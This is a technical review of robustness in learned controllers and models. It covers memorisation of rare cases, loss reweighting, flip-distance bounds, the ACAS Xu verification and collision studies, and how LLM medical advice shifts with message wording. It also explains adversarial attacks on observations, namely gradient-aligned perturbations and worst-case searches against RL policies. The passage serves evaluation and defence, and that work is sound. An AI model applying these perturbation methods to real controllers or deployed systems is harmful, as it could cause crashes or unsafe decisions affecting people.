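Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show how a network can fit rare examples perfectly without learning anything useful from them. Their example is telling cows from camels when most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. In their simulated version, the "background" matched the correct answer in 90% of the training examples and was easier to learn than the "animal", so the network learned it first. When the examples had no other distinguishing details, the network could fit the other 10%, the exceptions, only by learning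 the animal, and it then worked well on new examples. When each example also contained its own random details, the network used these to memorise the exceptions. Its training loss fell to zero, so there was no error left to make it learn the animal, and it failed on new exceptions.

Real images gave similar results. On a data set of celebrity faces, standard training achieved 95.6% average accuracy but only 47.2% on the group it handled worst. Bayat and colleagues then gave more emphasis to examples that a network got wrong when it hadn't trained on them. This raised the worst group's accuracy to 90.5% and lowered the average to 92.4%. A braking controller could fail in the same way if nearly all its recorded stops were behind cars with lit brake lights. It could learn to respond to the lights, memorise the few stops for unlit obstacles, and fail to brake for a new unlit obstacle, such as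 a fallen tree.

### The gap between methods and driving data

Liu and Feng write that existing methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than 1,000 to 1. They put the ratio for driving at a million to one and conclude that driving poses a different kind of problem.

The support for these two figures is uneven. For the million, Liu and Feng cite Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculations, which did not count examples in training sets, so the figure is more a plausible order of magnitude than a measurement. The limit of 1,000 may partly reflect which ratios researchers have tried. In their draft, Liu and Feng gave it as the range most studies focus on, which is a weaker claim than that the methods fail beyond it.

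The difficulty of the problem depends on the number of different rare examples as well as their ratio to common ones. A billion images with one rare image per million include about 1,000 rare ones, while 10,000 images with one per thousand include about ten. The ratio determines how noisy the gradient is under ordinary sampling, but the number of different rare examples limits what any method can learn from them, and only new examples can raise that limit.

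### Why weights can stop working

Reweighting may also have little influence on the final model if the network is large enough to fit every training example. Such a network doesn't have to trade errors on common examples against errors on rare ones.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the proportion of test images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. A large change in the weights made no more difference than chance variation between training runs. Models with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting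 point agreed on 78%. The 82% is slightly inflated because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks.

Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one animal to create an imbalance, and weights also failed to correct it. Removing the examples did change the predictions, so they suggest undersampling as an alternative when the data set is large enough.

The explanation lies in the shape of the loss. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a margin z, the cross-entropy is close to e^(−z). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

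w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

A weight of 100,000 therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5. Training can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, and as they grow, a fixed difference of 11.5 matters less and less. For simple linear models, earlier work had proved that the decision boundary approaches the one with the largest distance to the nearest training examples. Repeating an example does not change these distances, so it does not change the boundary that training approaches. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory to deep networks.

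Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, conclude that importance weighting fails because of the loss function, not the size of the network. They replace the loss with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/z for a large margin z. Weighting an example by w then gives w/z = 1/(z/w), which is the same as dividing its margin by w, and this has the same proportional effect however large the margin becomes. On imbalanced image data, their reweighted loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over reweighted cross-entropy.

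*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) helps explain why loss weights matter early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without loss weights, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it began to distinguish the two rare digits only at step 183. With loss weights, it had improved on all four by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that rare distinctions take about √R times as long to learn as common ones, where R is the imbalance ratio. If this held at a million to one, rare distinctions would take 1,000 times as long, though their experiment used a ratio of only 10 to 1.

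How much the fading matters depends on how long training lasts. Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 passes through the data before the effect of extreme weights settled in a language model that developers typically train for three or four passes. Penalising large parameters also preserved some of the effect. A driving network may never fit all its data, because human drivers act differently in nearly identical situations. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when only a network's last layer is retrained and that layer has too few parameters to fit every example, so it must still trade some examples off against others. Reweighting is therefore still worth trying, but a developer should check its effect on rare cases that were not in the training data.

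### Why rare examples have to be memorised

Bayat and colleagues treat memorisation as a failure, but sometimes it is the only way to learn about a rare situation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how strongly a network memorises the label y_i of an example x_i as

Pr[predicts y_i after training with the example] − Pr[predicts y_i after training without it]

Suppose 95% of training runs produce a controller that brakes for a particular overturned lorry if the training data includes a recording of it, and 15% do if the data doesn't. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.80.

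Feldman models data as a mixture of many small groups, such as different kinds of obstacle seen from different angles. In a data set of n examples, some groups will appear exactly once. If such a group has a true frequency of around 1/n, more examples of it will probably turn up in use, and memorising the one example helps. The group may instead be so rare that it will probably never appear again. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner that ignores all such examples also ignores the useful ones, and there can be enough of these to raise its error rate considerably.

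The cost of failing to fit one of these single examples is the average frequency of the groups that appear once:

τ₁ = E[α² · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a group. The factor α · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the probability that a group appears exactly once in n draws. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each unfitted example then adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their group. If a learner guesses among ten classes for all of these, it gets nine-tenths of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 7 percentage points of error. The best possible learner would have an error rate of about 15%.

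Feldman measures average error, which the very rarest groups hardly affect. In a safety-critical controller, mistakes on those groups can still do great harm. A group that is a hundred times rarer than another deserves the same attention if each mistake on it does a hundred times as much harm.

The argument also requires that memorising one example improves predictions for others in its group. Feldman's account and Bayat and colleagues' experiments differ on this point. A controller that memorises the lorry by its shape may recognise the next one, but it won't if it memorises a smear on the camera lens in that recording instead. Feldman reports that in later work with Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorised images from the training data significantly reduced accuracy, and that they found many pairs of similar, unusual images where the model had to train on one to recognise the other. So at least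 some memorisation is useful, but a high score on the rare training examples does not show whether a controller has memorised something useful.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a network is discouraged from memorising. They gave each training image a random label and added a small component that tried to predict this label from the network's internal representation. Random labels have no pattern, so the component can succeed only if the representation identifies individual images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs, it predicted about 70% of the labels correctly. Penalising the network for these successes reduced memorisation and raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. But the accuracy gain disappeared when they trained on small fractions of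 ImageNet, and the network could no longer recognise classes with few examples when they trained on a version with very uneven class sizes. The results support Feldman's claim that rare cases depend most on memorisation, although the networks were image classifiers, not controllers.

Memorising rare cases conflicts with privacy, which matters for medical advice. Differentially private training prevents a model from memorising individual records by limiting how much any one person's record can affect it. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which such training cut accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%, and other work that found larger drops in accuracy for under-represented groups. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which a model recognises atypical examples only by memorising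 them. A treatment adviser trained this way could be least reliable for patients with unusual conditions, for whom doctors may most want advice.

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, memorise rare examples later than common ones. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says that memorisation can be harmful when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical results apply to typical data sets.

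If memorised examples could be combined, a controller might need far fewer of them. A developer could collect some recordings of overturned lorries and some of thick fog, without waiting for an overturned lorry in thick fog. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) offers some support, with a proof for linear models and experiments on small neural networks in which memorising rare features helped with combinations that the training data lacked. Combining examples can't help where the combination changes the correct action. A driver who knows how to brake on ice and how to steer round an obstacle still has to learn that doing both at once can make the car skid.

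## Where a controller's recommendation changes

In the braking example, the controller chose "continue" at 20.3 m but "brake" at 20.0 m and 20.6 m. How far an input must move before the action changes depends on the scores the controller uses to choose an action.

### Scores and decision boundaries

A controller with a fixed list of actions usually computes a score for each one and takes the highest. Suppose that at 20 m/s, with an obstacle 30 m ahead, the braking network gives "brake" a score of 0.7 and "continue" a score of 0.3. At 200 m the scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Write the difference between them as

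g(x) = s_brake(x) − s_continue(x)

The braking score minus the not-braking score, g, is +0.4 at 30 m and −0.8 at 200 m. The layers of a standard neural network are continuous functions, so g is also continuous and must pass through zero between those distances. The decision boundary lies where g = 0. Close to it, the scores might change from 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501 over a few centimetres. The action still jumps from braking to not braking, because the controller picks the action with the higher score, however small the difference.

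With two inputs, the boundary is a curve. The stopping rule from the braking example puts it at a distance of v²/16 + v/2, which is 35 m at 20 m/s and 11.25 m at 10 m/s. A trained network only approximates this curve, and it may have extra boundaries. One such boundary surrounds the patch of "continue" near 20.3 m, deep inside the region where the car should brake.

### Passing an obstacle on the left or right

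Even a controller that outputs a steering angle, instead of choosing from a list, sometimes has to make such jumps to avoid a collision. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road and the car is already close. If the car is towards the left, it only has time to pass on the left, so the controller must steer left, and likewise for the right. If the steering angle varies continuously with the car's position, it must be zero somewhere in between, and from there the car drives straight into the obstacle.

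*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that in some scenarios a continuous policy inevitably breaks the safety constraint. A safe policy must then switch abruptly between actions as the input changes, or allow several actions for the same input. The paper proposes a network that outputs a mixture of bell curves over the possible actions, so "left" and "right" can each have a peak. Behaviour cloning with a single output can fail in these scenarios even with good data. If half the drivers steer 10° left around an obstacle and half steer 10° right, the angle with the smallest average squared error is 0°, which is straight towards the obstacle.

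The jump in steering is unavoidable only if the car cannot pass the obstacle on the same side from every position. A car that detects the obstacle 300 m away could always pass on the left, so its steering could vary smoothly. Earlier detection can therefore remove a jump that better training could not remove.

### The flip distance

The margin and the Lipschitz constant together give a distance within which the action cannot change. Let a be the chosen action and b another action, and let g now be the score of a minus the score of b. At the input x this difference is the margin, m. If L is a Lipschitz constant of g, then for any perturbation δ,

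|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. The difference can therefore fall by at most L · ‖δ‖:

g(x + δ) ≥ m − L · ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < m / L

so no smaller perturbation can make b overtake a. With a margin of 0.4 and a constant of 8, this distance is 0.4/8 = 0.05. On the input scale that Prebet and colleagues used, if the top speed is 40 m/s, one unit stands for 200 m of distance or 80 m/s of speed. A limit of 0.05 on each input then allows errors of 10 m and 4 m/s.

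If there are more than two actions, each alternative has its own margin and its own constant, and the guaranteed distance is the smallest ratio of margin to constant. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) trains networks to increase this smallest ratio. An action that scores below the second-highest can set the limit if its constant is large enough. For example, an alternative with a margin of 0.4 and a constant of 8 is at least 0.05 away, but one with a margin of 0.6 and a constant of 30 may be only 0.02 away.

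Some researchers use one constant, L, for the whole list of scores. With straight-line distances, the guarantee is then m/(√2 · L), because one score can fall while the other rises. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) uses this form in its review of ten years of work on networks with small, known constants.

The flip distance is a lower limit on how far the input must move before the recommendation changes. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the constant alone cannot give a larger limit, because some function with that constant changes its answer exactly at that distance. A particular network may keep the same answer over a much larger distance. If g changes by at most 1 per unit of input in the area around x, instead of 8, the nearest change is at least 0.4 away.

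A large margin alone does not guarantee that a recommendation will survive a small input change. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin from 0.4 to 4 without changing any decision, but it also raises the Lipschitz constant from 8 to 80, so the flip distance is still 0.05. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that a standard network may have a much larger margin than a constrained one and still lose it after a far smaller input change.

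### Which changes are faults

To judge whether a change of action would be right or wrong, a tester has to know which actions are safe at each input. The flip distance does not include this information. In the braking example, the switch at 35 m is correct and the one at 20.3 m is unsafe. If the car has room on both sides of an obstacle, switching from left to right is harmless.

A controller can also fail by keeping the same recommendation when it should change it. A controller that always continues has an infinite flip distance, but it hits every obstacle in its path. A proof that the action stays the same near x is therefore useful only if that action is right for every input in that area. Close to a point where the action should change, there may be no single action that is right for all of them.

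A change in recommendation that is harmless once can also become dangerous if it keeps recurring. For example, a car that switches between left and right every tenth of a second may fail to steer around an obstacle. One way to discourage repeated switching is to give the controller its previous action as an input, as in the aircraft system ACAS Xu.

### ACAS Xu

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. ACAS X is a newer system of this kind, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice in advance for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype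 in which 45 networks replaced the table and took up less than 3 MB.

The system has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

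The controller gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5° per second, or a strong left or right turn of 3° per second.

The last two inputs, the previous advisory and the time setting, determine which network to use. There are five possible previous advisories and nine time settings, so there are 45 networks. Each takes the other five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each network has about 13,300 parameters, for a total of about 600,000. In this system the lowest score is the best, so the margin is the second-lowest score minus the lowest. The flip-distance argument is otherwise the same, but it applies only within one network. When the time setting changes, the system switches to a different network and all the scores can jump.

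### What Reluplex proved

Testers had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every possible input. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a tool that can prove statements about whole regions of inputs.

Every ReLU unit is either on (passing its value through) or off (returning zero). Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function and standard methods can analyse it. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and at first allows a unit's output not to match its input. It then corrects these mismatches one by one, and treats a unit's on and off cases separately only if that unit repeatedly needs correcting. Often, it was enough to split about 10% of the units into separate cases.

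For each property, the tool searches for an input that violates it. If it finds one, the property is false. If it can show that there are none, the property is proved. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
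| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn | 42 | Proved |
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the network advises a turn | 42 | Proved |
| The network gives the expected advice in a particular region (four separate properties) | 1 each | Proved |
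| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. They also note that Reluplex's proofs are not completely reliable, because its ordinary computer arithmetic introduces rounding errors.

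They also measured flip distances by testing whether changing each of five inputs to one network by up to δ could change the advisory. For three inputs, no change was possible even at δ = 0.1, the largest value tested. For the other two, the advisory could change at 0.05 but not at 0.025. Flip distances within one network can therefore differ by more than a factor of two, so we can't infer much about other inputs from testing a single one. The test counts every change of advisory, whether or not the new one is safe.

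Even the proved properties do not show that the system prevents collisions. In the third row of the table, the intruder is at most 1,800 ft ahead and the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they would meet within a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 ft in that time, which makes advising one correct but far too late. Checking whether the system prevents collisions requires following a whole encounter.

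### Collisions in closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this under very favourable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. They defined a near mid-air collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally with no vertical separation.

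They worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups and, for each group, calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that led there, and repeated this until they either ran out of positions or reached a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other. They rounded the networks' inputs to make the calculation manageable, then replayed each dangerous encounter with the original networks and exact inputs. It usually took less than a minute to find a real collision.

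In one encounter at equal altitude, the starting values were:

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Distance to the intruder | 61,462 ft |
| Direction of the intruder | 165° to the left of the aircraft's nose (almost directly behind) |
| Intruder's heading | 17° to the right of the aircraft's own |
| Aircraft's speed | 114 ft/s (78 mph) |
| Intruder's speed | 1,100 ft/s (750 mph) |

Given these values, the intruder would have crossed well behind, no closer than about 4,300 ft, if neither aircraft had turned. For the first seven seconds the system gave no turn advice. Then, with the intruder still more than ten miles away, it advised a weak right turn. Over the next 54 seconds it turned the aircraft nearly 90°, into the intruder's path, and the two came within 254 ft of each other. The change of advice was unsafe because the aircraft would have stayed well apart without it. The networks may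 have reproduced an error already in the table.

Bak and Tran think the way the system represents angles probably caused another collision. An intruder directly behind the aircraft can have a direction of either 180° or −180°. As the intruder passed behind the aircraft, its direction jumped from one value to the other and the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right". The intruder had hardly moved, but the network's input had changed by 360°, so a large flip distance measured on the inputs would not rule out such a switch. Other researchers studied a simplified version of the system that uses x and y coordinates, which have no such jump.

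In a third collision, the controller first advised a turn in the same second that a change in its time setting made it switch to a different network. The timing may be a coincidence, because the intruder was also getting closer.

Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions. The system with rounded inputs had no collisions if the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. At 964 ft/s, they found a collision in the original system.

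Random simulation also found collisions, but rarely. At equal altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000. When the starting altitudes differed, 150 million encounters produced only seven. An evaluation by simulation alone could easily miss collisions in encounters that start at different altitudes.

These rates do not measure how often the prototype would cause collisions in service, because the random encounters covered the whole operating range evenly, and an aircraft flying at 78 mph will seldom have another behind it at 750 mph. The usual measure of such systems compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system. The prototype could do well on that measure and still cause a few near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The results apply only to this early prototype, not to later versions of ACAS Xu.

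### Medical advice that changes with wording

The flip-distance bound is hard to apply to a patient's message because wording has no natural unit of distance. Researchers can instead change the message in ways that should not matter medically and count how often the advice changes.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, did this with four language models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, based on summaries that GPT-4 had written, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions that depend on a patient's sex. They made nine altered versions of each message, including one with typing errors at 3% of its characters, one entirely in lower case, and one with "colourful" additions such as "wow" and "really".

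Each model answered each message three times. A second model recorded whether the answers advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource. Because the models' answers are partly random, Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate at which repeated answers to the original message differed. The table gives the remaining increase, in percentage points, for advice on managing at home.

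| Change to the message | Any change in advice | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The last column counts unsafe changes, in which the model switched to home care although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more than that. It covers only the messages with reliable answers from clinicians. Advice on visits and tests changed less often, by up to 5.4 and 6.9 points. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the increase in unsafe advice.

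MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the results as a 7 to 9 percent rise in suggestions to manage at home. In the paper it covers, figures of this size are for changes of advice in either direction. Changes towards home care rose by between 1.0 and 6.5 percentage points.

Some of the altered messages could justify different advice. Saying that a patient "maybe" has a rash is slightly different from saying that the patient has one. A language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, so it may have altered the meaning in other ways too. Converting messages to lower case is a cleaner test because a simple program did it without changing the words. Advice still changed 6.0 points more often, and unsafe changes were 4.6 points more common.

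In a separate test, the models had to diagnose about 1,300 cases from medical exam questions and dermatology collections, presented as written summaries or simulated conversations. The alterations reduced accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every format.

It is less clear whether the size of these effects depends on randomness in the answers. The researchers repeated the main experiment with the randomness switched off, but reported the results inconsistently. In the text, they assume that advice on the original messages never changes and give an average of 24% for the altered ones, but their table lists 24% for the original messages.

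People are also inconsistent, so a fair comparison needs human answers to the same messages. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, collected answers from 36 medical students for 800 versions of patient cases. They conclude that changes in gender and style affected the models' advice more than the students'. But the students advised patients to manage at home far more often than the models, which almost never did.

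The models rarely recommended home care, which makes their stability scores hard to compare with the students'. The study measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the altered one. Mutual information cannot exceed the variability of the answers. If a model advises home care in 1% of cases, its score can be at most 0.08 bits, even if its advice never changes. Someone who advises home care in 40% of cases can score up to 0.97 bits. The models' lower scores could therefore partly reflect how rarely they recommended home care, and the scores alone do not show that the models were more sensitive than the students.

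*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) examines how models respond to the way patients frame their questions, and *CLEAR* (2026) examines noisy and ambiguous medical information. The models in both 2025 studies are now several generations old, so the rates in the table may not apply to current models.

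## How a network turns a small input change into a large output change

The braking controller has two inputs, so an error in its observation can take only a few forms. A camera-based controller has thousands of inputs, and changes too small to notice in any one of them can together change its action.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the score difference g between "brake" and "continue" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1:

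g(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_10000·x_10000

Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Now change each pixel by 0.01, which is 1% of its range. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to g, and the total is

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The typical total (one standard deviation) is

√10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01

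The aligned changes therefore move the score a hundred times as far as random changes of the same size. With n inputs and equal weights, the factor is √n.

A shift of 1.0 is large for this controller. If the pixel values varied independently and evenly between 0 and 1, g would have a standard deviation of only about 0.29 across images.

With a margin of 0.4, aligned changes of just over 0.004 per pixel flip the decision. Random changes of 0.01 per pixel would flip it only if their combined effect landed 40 standard deviations from its average, which has a probability below e^(−800). No feasible number of random tests would find such a case, so a controller can pass them all and still fail under a worst-case perturbation.

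Adding inputs widens this gap without necessarily making the controller more fragile. Suppose a new camera has four times as many pixels and each weight shrinks to a quarter of its size. The aligned changes still add up to 1.0, but the random total halves to 0.005. The controller is as vulnerable as before, but random tests reveal even less of that vulnerability.

### Deep networks

A deep network is more than one weighted sum, but a ReLU network reduces to one as long as no unit switches on or off. Close to an input x, the weight of each pixel is the gradient ∂g/∂x_i, the rate at which g changes with that pixel. The largest change that a small perturbation can cause is then about

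ε · Σ |∂g/∂x_i|

Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input in a single pass, so finding the worst direction for a small input change takes little computation. A larger change switches some units on or off, which alters the gradients. A thorough search therefore moves in small steps and recalculates the gradients after each one.

Additional layers can amplify a change further. If each layer can double the size of a change, six layers can multiply it by up to 2⁶ = 64. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network, but it is usually far too large, because the change that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most.

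Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linear explanation in 2014. Earlier explanations had focused on the networks' nonlinearity. The linear explanation works best for controllers with many inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have only five, so aligned errors affect the output only about √5, or 2.2, times as much as random ones. Unsafe switches in a network with so few inputs are more likely to come from steep slopes or misplaced decision boundaries.

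### Predictive but fragile features

The linear explanation covers how small changes add up, but not why training would produce weights that allow this. One possible reason is that the fragile patterns in the data are useful. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued this in 2018 using a simple model, which the following example adapts.

Suppose a controller can detect an obstacle either from its outline or from 10,000 faint texture measurements. The outline gives the right answer 95% of the time. Each texture measurement averages +0.03 when an obstacle is present and −0.03 when the road is clear, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, so a single measurement is right only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. This puts the signal three standard deviations from zero, so the average is right 99.87% of the time.

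A controller trained for accuracy will therefore use the textures. Shifting each measurement by 0.06 in the wrong direction, a small change compared with its ordinary noise, moves the average from +0.03 to −0.03. The average is then wrong 99.87% of the time, while the outline is unaffected. A controller that ignored the textures would resist this shift, but it would be right only 95% of the time on ordinary inputs.

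Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for this account in 2019. They altered images slightly so that a trained network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the class the network had assigned, which looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered images much better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that do predict the class.

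A fragile feature may be reliable in every natural photograph, unlike the grass behind the cows in Bayat and colleagues' example. If so, training on more photographs of the same kind would not teach the network to stop using that feature.

### When only the observation changes

Research on worst-case perturbations began with image classifiers. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes invisible to people could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same altered image often fooled a second network. In 2017, researchers applied similar methods to policies that play Atari video games, and some of the researchers altered the observation at only a few time steps.

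A controller needs a different definition of failure from a classifier, because a single wrong action may do no harm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, supply one with the state-adversarial decision process. It adds an adversary ν to the usual states, actions and rewards. Each true state s has a set B(s) of permitted observations, such as all those within ε of s. The adversary picks one of them, ν(s), and the controller acts on it:

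action drawn from π(· | ν(s))

next state drawn from p(· | s, action)

The next state depends on the true state s, which the adversary leaves unchanged. In the paper's example, a car with a GPS error plans a route that takes it into a wall. The adversary represents the worst error the sensor might make.

For a fixed policy, the worst-case value V satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

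Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for V leads to the correct answer, so a tester can calculate the worst case exactly in a small problem.

Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any other. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example where this fails because an adversary misreports the state. The normally optimal policy gets no reward, but a policy that acts at random in every state gets some, because it ignores its observations. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, because raising the worst-case value of one state can lower that of another.

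A further theorem limits how much reward the adversary can take away:

loss ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

R_max is the largest reward in one step, and D is the total variation distance, the most by which any permitted perturbation can change the probability of any set of actions. With γ = 0.99, the theorem limits the difference between two reward totals to about 19,800 · R_max · D. Two totals can never differ by more than 200 · R_max, so the theorem is informative only if D is below about 1%. For a controller that always takes its top-scoring action, D is 1 if a permitted perturbation can change the action in any state, which makes the limit useless, and 0 otherwise. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to train smooth policies than as a guarantee about any particular policy.

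### Random noise and worst-case searches

Zhang and colleagues tested controllers for simulated walking robots, changing each input by at most 0.05 or 0.075 on a normalized scale. The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes.

| Robot | No perturbation | Random noise | Weaker search | Strongest search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-legged hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 734 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 914 |
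| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 884 |

Random noise reduced the walker's reward by 3%, while the input changes found by the strongest search reduced it by 80%. The walker has only 17 inputs, so under the linear argument aligned changes would have about four times the effect of random ones. Much of the lost reward probably comes from repeated changes, since the search can push the robot off balance at every step.

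The weaker search barely affected the walker or the humanoid, so a tester who used it alone would have judged both controllers robust. Such tests can show that a controller is fragile, but a good result may only mean that the search was poor.

The effect was more extreme in video games. In Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered the score from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible.

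A search for harmful input changes can alter every action a controller takes and still miss the worst outcome. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid in which the best and worst routes pass through the same square and both leave it to the right. A search that always steers the controller away from its normal action would stop it from going right, and so keep it off the worst route. The paper's alternative first looks for the most harmful sequence of actions, then for observations that lead the controller to follow it. In most of the games and robot tasks tested, this reduced the reward more than earlier methods did.

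### Controllers trained with safety limits

A controller can also become dangerous without the drop in reward that might alert an operator. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied controllers trained to maximize reward while keeping their expected safety violations below a limit κ. In many such tasks, breaking the limit would earn more reward, as when a car is rewarded for speed but has a speed limit.

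In these tasks, the best permitted policy provably has expected violations of exactly κ, the allowed limit. A policy below the limit could earn more reward by sometimes switching to a faster, less safe policy. Training therefore pushes the controller up to the limit, where a small error in its observations can make it exceed κ.

Their experiments used simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. Without perturbations, the car trained to drive fast between two boundaries had an average violation score of 0.16. Perturbing its observations by at most 0.05 raised the score to 184 and the reward from 561 to 625. Perturbations chosen to maximize reward caused as many violations as those chosen to cause violations. The reward-maximizing perturbations raised reward in four of the six tasks and lowered it sharply in the other two. Earlier methods designed to change the action as much as possible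 were often ineffective, because a robot that moves badly may never get near the danger. In one task, such a method caused fewer violations than random noise.

Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm from altering a single observation:

increase in expected violations ≤ 2 · L · ε · C · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

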